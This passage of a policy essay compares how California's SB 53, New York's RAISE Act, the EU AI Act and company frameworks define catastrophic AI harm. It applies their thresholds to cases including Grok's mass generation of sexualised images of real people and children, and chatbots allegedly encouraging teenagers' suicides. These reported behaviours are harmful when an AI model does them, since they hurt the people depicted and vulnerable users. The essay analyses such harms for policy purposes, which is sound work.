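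The same document prints the amendments that Wiener had agreed to make, which lower the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The staff explained the larger amendments in detail, including those on audits, revenue and incident reporting. The new casualty figure appears without comment in the marked-up bill, which follows a remark about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The change is substantive because it extends the definition to events with between 51 and 100 casualties. It may have been intended to strengthen the bill, as the amendments generally were, but the staff gave no reason for choosing 50 rather than 20 or 80. A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September version repeats the new figure without explanation.

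The dollar limit had meanwhile moved the other way, from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion. If the casualty and dollar limits are meant to mark equally grave events, one casualty was equivalent to $10 million of damage in the July draft and is equivalent to $20 million in the amended bill. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it is equivalent to $100 million on the lowest reading of both figures. It would be unfair to call any of these amounts a deliberate valuation of life, because nobody seems to have derived one limit from the other.

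The single-incident rule is better documented, though only through one side's objections. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the draft contradicted itself by listing a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The final text keeps only the single incident. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, including "narrowing and refining various definitions", but doesn't specifically discuss the dropped words. Legislators probably removed them in response to the trade groups, and the practical effect was large. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of two million people could have counted as one scheme under the July wording, but might count as two million separate incidents under the final text.

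Opponents won other changes to the definition. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and crimes a model committed with "limited" human intervention. The final text covers such conduct only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The exclusions for public information and for lost equity value were also late additions.

Staff did explain the list of mechanisms. They followed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other existing technologies pose. Staff wrote that each listed mechanism would once have required expert knowledge. This is a reasonable way to choose which causes to cover, but it doesn't help decide how many victims the threshold should require.

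Legislators briefly discussed a harm far below the casualty threshold. At the September hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked what the worst scenario was. Wiener mentioned weapons, the banking system and the electric grid, and then models that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He said that this was "catastrophic for that family" but that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". One suicide could not reach the casualty threshold. It might be a critical safety incident, but only if the state treated a harmful conversation as a loss of control. Nobody on the committee pursued the question. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 the next day and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the day after, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed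 it on 29 September.

### New York adopts California's number

New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* summarises as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian wording and kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency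 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the governor's memorandum as saying that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with California's definition, including the single incident, the three mechanisms and the exclusions. New York's casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 as part of this general alignment of the two laws. Alignment is sensible because a developer can then run one assessment for both states. But New York adopted a number for which California had published no reasons, and because New York copied it, the states' agreement is not independent evidence that 50 is right.

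The two laws differ more in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. It uses California's definition of these incidents, so one injury can again be enough. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and from 2028 its annual report may recommend updates to any part of the law. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office could propose a different definition of catastrophic harm.

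### The European Union names kinds of harm

Article 3 of the EU AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on a model.

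The EU definition has no casualty threshold like the American ones, and several of the effects it covers don't require any deaths. EU law treats freedom from discrimination as a fundamental right, so a model that led many employers to reject applicants from one minority could pose a systemic risk. The definition still uses words such as "significant" and "at scale", so it is doubtful that harm confined to one village would qualify. Without a number, a developer and a regulator can disagree about where the line is.

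The act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can also consider other signs, including dataset size, test results, and reach, according to the Californian working group, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One measure of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users. A model can therefore become subject to the act's duties partly because many people are exposed to it.

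Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them, and report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
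- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under EU law, one victim is enough, as in California, but no loss of control over the model is required, so a death that follows from an ordinary malfunction can qualify. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand safeguards and restrict or recall a model.

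The broad definition is narrower in practice. Most of the detail on how to comply is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Three of the four are close to the mechanisms in California's definition.

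Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include discrimination and harm to privacy and public mental health. Of all these rules, this requirement most clearly allows concentrated harm to count. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether such a risk is systemic for its model. It also proposes the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, usually as a tier of capability. A provider could consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk, and test in depth only for the four mandatory risks. The Commission could challenge that conclusion, but it would have no fixed amount of harm to cite.

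### Anthropic's federal proposal, and liability

Congress has not enacted a comparable definition. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the federal government. It describes catastrophic risk as a material contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage". It gives no figures, but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53.

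Anthropic would have much more depend on that definition than California does. Developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of these, and an independent evaluator would review the results. One option Anthropic lists for lawmakers is an agency that could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. If Congress copied SB 53's definition, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would help determine when the agency could act. California's legislators chose those figures for a disclosure law, and they may or may not be right for deciding when a government can stop a model. A threshold that only reduced what a company had to publish under California's law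 could prevent the agency from acting.

Like California's law, Anthropic's proposal includes no provision for updating the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. It would, however, raise the $500 million revenue test for covered developers with inflation and have an agency review the criteria for coverage every year.

A threshold could also limit liability, if lawmakers gave developers immunity in return for compliance. Neither state has done this. Both laws add to developers' duties under other laws, so a victim can still sue for negligence, regardless of how many people were harmed. New York's act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Anthropic proposes that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give developers immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. For people harmed in incidents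 with fewer than 50 casualties, keeping developers liable may matter more than the definition of catastrophe, since ordinary lawsuits would be among their main remedies.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Number | Unit | Single-incident rule | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no figure, or at least $500 million | Casualties; damage | No; a series of cyberattacks could count together | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; annual audits |
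| California, SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100, or more than $1 billion | People killed or seriously injured; damage to rights in money or property | No; a scheme or course of conduct also counted | Published safety protocol and transparency reports |
| California, SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | People killed or seriously injured; property damage or loss | Yes | Published framework and risk summaries; fines up to $1 million per violation |
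| New York, RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Similar duties; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California and New York, critical safety incident | One | Person killed or injured after loss of control or a breach of model weights | Each incident counts separately | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
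| European Union, systemic risk | None | Effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | No | Assess and reduce the risk; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Union, serious incident | One | Person killed or seriously harmed, among other grounds | Each incident counts separately | Report to the authorities |
| United States, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | In line with SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, if Congress copied SB 53 | Testing and independent evaluation; possible power to block models |

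## Which harms to particular groups do the thresholds leave out, and why?

Some harms fall outside the definitions of catastrophe because they are too small. Many others would be excluded at any size, because the definitions cover only certain causes and kinds of damage. A new way of counting victims can therefore help protect particular groups only from harms that were excluded for their size.

### Six filters

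California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can each exclude a harm in several ways:

1. Casualty number: more than 50 for SB 53, thousands for OpenAI.
2. Dollar figure: more than $1 billion for SB 53, hundreds of billions for OpenAI.
3. Single-incident rule: only SB 53 has one.
4. Listed mechanism: the three in SB 53, or OpenAI's Tracked Categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
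5. Causation: a material contribution for SB 53, and for OpenAI a causal path to an outcome that nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021.
6. Kind of harm: both count only death, serious injury and financial or property loss.

The casualty number and the dollar figure are alternatives, so a harm fails on size only if it misses both.

Cases A to D need more detail before the filters can be applied to them. Suppose that in Cases A and D the attackers use a chemical or biological weapon that they could not have made without a frontier model. In Case B, a frontier model carries out the cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. In Case C, hospital software that runs on a frontier model recommends the wrong dose of a drug for patients from one minority.

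| Case and rule | Casualties | Dollars | Single incident | Mechanism | Causation | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small group), SB 53 | Fails: 45 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A, OpenAI | Fails: 45 | Fails | No rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B (poor region), SB 53 | Fails: none | Fails: $600 million | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B, OpenAI | Fails: none | Fails: $600 million | No rule | Passes | Passes if older tools could not do it | Passes |
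| C (accumulation), SB 53 | Passes if the deaths count together | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| C, OpenAI | Fails: 200 | Fails | No rule | Fails | Probably fails: older software could make the same error | Passes |
| D (uneven catastrophe), SB 53 | Passes | Not needed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| D, OpenAI | Passes | Not needed | No rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Cases A and B fall short of the thresholds only in size, and they narrowly miss California's. Case A would pass 50 deaths if each death counted as 1.12, and Case B would pass $1 billion if each dollar counted as $1.67. To meet OpenAI's much higher figures, each death in Case A would have to count as about 44, and each dollar in Case B as more than $330.

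Case C would fall outside SB 53 even if a court decided that all 200 deaths were one incident, because a dosing error involves no weapon, crime or loss of control. OpenAI's framework would leave it out even with 20,000 deaths, since no Tracked Category covers medical mistakes.

Case D passes under both rules only because of the weapon. If 5,000 people died because a faulty flood-warning system gave no alert, and 4,000 of them belonged to the same small group, the event would fail on mechanism, as Case C does.

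The table classifies events after they have happened, which makes the rules look harsher on small groups than they are. Developers assess what a model could do, so safeguards against a chemical attack on a city also protect the small settlement. Its residents lose that protection only if the capability could never do much damage, for instance because it worked only against one unusual local water system.

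### Sexualised images from Grok

The invented cases all involve death or lost property, but one of the best-documented harms from a current AI model involves neither. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Grok posted the results publicly.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that there were just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children.

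The CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on 101 examples. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and judged 101 to be sexualised images of children. With so few examples, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine who had consented. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images non-consensual, which the sample doesn't establish. Nobody has counted the victims, and one woman might appear in one image or in hundreds.

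Even so, the episode was very large and harmed mostly women, yet it fails nearly every filter. It caused no known deaths. A court might accept severe psychological harm as "serious injury", but each victim's injury would probably count as a separate incident. The loss of privacy and dignity isn't property damage. SB 53's mechanisms don't include making such images, and a human user asked for each one.

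The episode might pass only the causation filter, since Grok made the images itself. X put the responsibility on users, saying in a statement that TechSpot quotes that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. That rule may be fair for punishing users, but it doesn't show that the model's contribution was immaterial. OpenAI's requirement that the outcome be new is harder to apply. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first app for undressing women in photographs to around 2019. But OpenAI's test also considers scale, and the Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

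### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Several American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. On one day that November, plaintiffs in California filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

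These are allegations, and no official body counts such deaths. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure shows how many people at risk talk to the chatbot, but not how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

Both definitions cover death, so these cases meet a requirement that the Grok images do not. They fall short of the casualty threshold because each conversation is presumably a separate incident with one victim. Abolishing the single-incident rule would not be enough to include them, because they also do not involve a mechanism the definitions cover. A chatbot that responds roughly as its training shaped it to has not escaped anyone's control. SB 53's list of crimes does not include encouraging a suicide, which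 California treats as a separate crime from murder. Causation would also be contested, since many of the people who died had other troubles and other sources of information.

### Two older benefits scandals

Governments have also harmed large numbers of poor people with automated decisions. The best-known scandals are useful precedents because a government could use a frontier model to make the same kinds of decisions, although none of them involved frontier AI and one barely involved AI.

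Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government then sent a debt notice and left the person to disprove the debt.

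When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

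At 75 US cents to the Australian dollar, the asserted debts come to about US$1.3 billion and the money collected to about US$560 million. Robodebt passes California's dollar threshold only if a false debt counts as a loss before anyone pays it. The debts would also have to count as one incident, and one could argue that they do because one formula produced them all. Even if the courts accepted both points, Robodebt would not meet the requirement for how the harm is caused, because officials chose the formula and nobody lost control of it.

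The Dutch childcare benefits affair more clearly involved group membership. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many had to repay years of benefits. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a system that selected claims for closer checks. Some of the harm was financial and might count towards a dollar total, but the discrimination itself would not count under either definition.

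### What reweighting cannot fix

Giving extra weight to some victims would bring Cases A and B inside California's definition. The Grok images would stay outside it, because the harm to the women involves no recognised casualties or dollar losses to multiply. The suicides and Robodebt would have larger totals but would still have to pass the mechanism filter.

Catastrophe thresholds do ignore who is harmed, as people often complain, but in these examples the lists of mechanisms and kinds of harm account for most of the exclusions. Legislators would have to change those lists to include the documented harms, and the law would then cover a different subject.

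California's legislators seem to have wanted to keep the bill's subject narrow. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most ordinary malfunctions. That gap has little to do with distribution, although people who depend on badly maintained public services would probably suffer more from it than others.

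### The defence: other rules cover the rest

The companies answer that catastrophe frameworks were never meant to cover every harm. Anthropic, like OpenAI, deals with other harms elsewhere, through its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal legislation, would make addressing the most severe risks the primary goal of any frontier safety framework. In its wider policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists youth safety and deepfakes under separate headings from frontier model safety.

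There is a good case for this division. Discrimination, product liability and consumer law can protect a single victim, so they don't need a casualty threshold. Courts and specialist regulators also know more about employment or child protection than a team that tests whether models can help with nerve agents. Widening the catastrophe rules might weaken them, if companies spread the same staff over many more risks and wrote a few vague paragraphs about each.

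California addressed catastrophic risks and chatbot-related suicides in separate laws. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, lets people injured by a violation sue, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Anyone who objects that SB 53 ignores suicides therefore has to explain why it should also cover a harm that SB 243 addresses.

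But the defence works only if the other rules exist, apply to the companies responsible and take effect in time. Judging by the documented harms, these conditions are only partly met.

Non-consensual sexual images already violated Grok's terms of service, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports, but enforcement came late. X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January, according to Particle.news, and added technical blocks some days later. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. X then announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, anywhere. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material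 was still online.

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal case against X on 12 January. The case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). That day Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The case is slow partly because, in fairness to the company, Ofcom must publish a provisional decision and hear X's response before making a final one. In September, Ofcom (2026) was still warning technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate deepfakes.

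British law also has a gap in how it covers the model itself. It treats an AI-generated image shared on a social network like any other post. According to the law firm Katten, a chatbot falls outside the act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that can produce sexual deepfakes would not meet the last condition. Even so, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots of this kind. Ofcom could investigate X because Grok posted its images on a social network. Ofcom might have had more difficulty acting against a private app with the same model.

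A newer US law had a similar timing problem. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement did not take effect until May 2026, four months after the episode.

Product liability has done better for the families of people who died. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. A lawsuit over one death can therefore lead a company to change its product, even though one death is below SB 53's threshold of more than 50.

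The Raine case also shows a weakness in relying on usage policies, which the companies point to as the protection for people whom the catastrophe framework leaves out. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which bar people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and forbid its use for self-harm. A company is entitled to raise this defence, but here OpenAI used its policy against a victim's family.

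Robodebt is the clearest example of existing rules failing to stop a harm in time. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using income averaging. Individual claimants could win, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A dosing error like the one in Case C might persist in the same way while hospitals settle claims individually.

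The other layers reach all of these harms to some extent, and the defence is right that leaving a harm out of a catastrophe definition does not make it legal. But they mostly lack the step that makes frontier frameworks unusual, which is testing a model for a particular danger before release and holding it back if the safeguards aren't ready. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that OpenAI left persuasion to its terms of service and to monitoring after release. By contrast, Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning after concluding that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. This difference in treatment matters much more than whether the casualty threshold is 50 or 40.

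The EU AI Act partly closes this gap. It treats AI systems for essential public services as high risk and requires an assessment before they go on the market. That might cover a successor to the Dutch system, but it might not cover Robodebt, which estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, a calculation too simple to count as AI.

### Does a focus on catastrophe decide whose harms get attention?

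Some critics think the division of labour is unfair, because the harms at the top of the list get the money and the staff. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, made this argument in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers rather than harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and growing concentration of power.

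In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that ranking risks tends to leave out marginalised groups. Regulators have to decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and to compare things that may have no common measure, such as biodiversity loss and poverty. Fry argues that regulators fall back on their own perceptions to make these judgments, so the ranking repeats existing ideas about whose interests matter.

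Fry mainly criticises the EU AI Act's risk categories, and the paper acknowledges that there was little evidence yet of how they worked in practice. But the argument also applies quite well to California's list of three mechanisms, since somebody chose to include an autonomous theft and leave out a million sexualised images. Fry also distinguishes risks, whose probability people can estimate, from uncertainties, whose probability they can't. The harms the thresholds leave out are often the measurable ones. The CCDH could count Grok's images within weeks, while nobody has a reliable probability for an AI-assisted pandemic.

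Defenders of the thresholds can reasonably reply that the dangers that are hardest to measure may still be the largest, and that data on a pandemic would arrive only after it had begun. Poor and marginalised people would also probably suffer most in a catastrophe, so preventing one is not a concern only for the privileged.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim about attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the crude version of the claim, that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. It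 is weaker evidence about companies and legislatures, which must divide limited budgets and hearing time between the two.

### When lesser harms add up

The defence also assumes that catastrophes and everyday harms are separate problems. Kasirzadeh challenges that assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive account, which is the more familiar one, an extremely capable AI system causes a catastrophe fairly abruptly, for instance by escaping human control. In the accumulative account, many smaller AI harms weaken a society over years. Manipulation erodes trust, surveillance and rights violations undermine institutions, insecure systems spread, and economies become less stable. These problems worsen one another, and eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

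None of the filters in SB 53 would detect this process, because each harm along the way might be too small or of the wrong kind to count, and the final shock might have little to do with AI. Every developer could truthfully report that its model posed no catastrophic risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, assessments of catastrophic risk should include harms like the Grok episode because of what they contribute to later, as well as because of the harm to the women in the pictures.

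Nearly anything could count as a contribution. Social media, inflation and bad government also erode trust, and it would be very hard to show how much of a collapse came from one company's chatbot. A threshold that counted every contribution would apply to every model, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which one to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out slow harms partly because they allow time for correction. Robodebt makes that argument less convincing, since the Australian government continued the scheme for two years after a 2017 ruling against its method. But it did eventually end the scheme, and the country's institutions survived.

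The accumulative account is therefore a weak basis for a release threshold and a better argument for tracking smaller harms in one place. California's Office of Emergency Services already collects reports of critical safety incidents, but the Grok images and the chatbot deaths would probably not qualify.

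## Is it fair to count every casualty the same?

The casualty thresholds in California's law and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework count each victim once, whoever they are. This rule can affect some groups more than others because large disasters rarely kill at random. The best evidence for this comes from pandemics, which are among the outcomes AI companies hope to prevent by testing what their models know about biology.

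### Who dies in a pandemic?

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues estimated how many people a pandemic as deadly as the 1918–20 influenza would have killed in 2004. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, they used death registers from 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces. For each place they calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from normal years. The excess death rate varied more than 30-fold between countries, and income per head explained much of the difference. The researchers then built a statistical model relating the death rate to income and latitude, and applied it to the 2004 population.

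The model projected 62 million deaths, with a likely range of 51 to 81 million, and 96% of them in the developing world. About four fifths of the world's people lived there, so the death rate would have been roughly six times as high as in rich countries. CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* reports that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the projection was perhaps too optimistic about rich countries, because their projected death rate was a third of what it had been in 1918. Tripling the deaths in rich countries would still leave 89% of the total in poorer ones.

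COVID-19 deaths show the opposite pattern before adjusting for age. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, with 24% in high-income countries, which have about a sixth of the world's population, and only 4% in low-income ones. High-income countries had a disproportionate share mainly because nearly two thirds of the dead were 65 or older and rich countries have older populations. When WHO adjusted for age, the rates for high-income countries fell and those for low- and lower-middle-income countries rose considerably. A 70-year-old was probably in more danger in a poor country than in a rich one.

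Deaths were also uneven within countries. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Age-Specific All-Cause Mortality*, Faust, Renton and colleagues (2024) found that the US had 1.38 million more deaths from March 2020 to April 2023 than expected without the pandemic.

| Group | Excess deaths | Excess deaths per 100,000 people | Rise above expected deaths | Years of life lost per excess death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
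| American Indian or Alaska Native | 20,011 | 822 | 34% | 20.8 |
| Black | 228,316 | 549 | 20% | 18.6 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2,922 | 470 | 24% | 21.4 to 29.2 |
| White | 855,437 | 437 | 12% | 14.4 |
| Hispanic | 222,107 | 355 | 31% | 20.8 |
| Asian | 47,981 | 246 | 20% | 15.9 |

Most of the dead were White, but American Indians and Alaska Natives died at nearly twice the White rate. Hispanic people had a lower death rate than White people, largely because they are younger on average, yet their deaths rose much further above normal. Among people under 25, Black people made up 13.8% of the population and 51.4% of the excess deaths. Faust and colleagues calculate that about 252,000 fewer people would have died if deaths in every group had risen only as much as they did among White people of the same age.

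A disaster in a small group barely changes a national total. If there had been no excess deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives, the US total would still round to 1.4 million. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in COVID-19 Mortality*, Sumibcay, Kunichoff and Bassett (2024) make the same point about deaths attributed to COVID-19 and show that merging groups can also hide a disaster. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders had an age-adjusted rate of 404 deaths per 100,000 people. Statisticians have often combined them with Asian Americans, a much larger group with a low death rate, and the combined rate is 184.

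Countries also rank differently by total excess deaths than by excess deaths relative to their normal number of deaths. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that India had the most excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, at 4.74 million, and the United States the fourth most. But Peru had the largest rise above its normal number, at 97%. On that measure, India came 21st and the United States was not in the top 25.

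Disadvantaged people do not always suffer most. *Are we really all in this together?*, a study of Belgium's first COVID-19 wave, found no consistent link between social position and excess deaths. In some groups of the same age and sex, deaths rose more among the better-off, and care homes had by far the worst losses. It is safer to predict that a mass-casualty event will affect groups unequally than to predict which groups it will harm most.

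### Who do experts expect AI to harm?

No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

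On the scale the experts used, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-wide damage to democracy. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

One million deaths is about 20,000 times California's casualty figure. On the experts' scale, the 45 deaths in Case A would be "substantial", the middle of five levels, and the 5,000 deaths in Case D would be "severe", one level below the top. If the scale's two catastrophe figures are equally serious, it also equates one death with $100,000 of financial loss, while California's figures imply $20 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels might not match across different kinds of harm.

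The experts also rated vulnerability, which combined how exposed someone is to a risk with how badly it would hurt them. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, the latter meaning consumers, employees and other members of the public whom AI affects even if they do not use it. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among 14 sectors of the economy, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and gave lower ratings to sectors such as agriculture and hospitality.

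The surveyed experts expect harm to fall mostly on people who did not build the technology. The survey cannot show which members of the public would suffer most, because it had no questions about income, ethnicity or country. The sector ratings could mislead here. Agriculture scored low partly because it uses less AI, but a subsistence farmer whose savings disappear in an attack on a bank may be harmed more than the bank. 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, so few lived anywhere like the poor region in Case B.

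### What does a headcount assume?

A headcount relies on a principle economists call anonymity, which holds that swapping who is harmed does not change the judgement. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) illustrates it with three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet, whose levels of well-being are 1, 2 and 3. If the levels were 3, 1 and 2 instead, Tom would prefer that, but an impartial observer would have no reason to, since the same three levels occur either way.

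Headcounts apply an especially strong form of this principle. Suppose a disaster kills one of the three and reduces that person's well-being to 0. The levels are then 0, 2 and 3 if Tom dies, or 1, 2 and 0 if Harriet dies. These are different sets of levels, so someone who accepts anonymity about well-being could still think one death worse than the other. Under a headcount, the deaths are equal because each is one casualty. Someone can therefore reject headcounts without believing that either Tom or Harriet matters more than the other.

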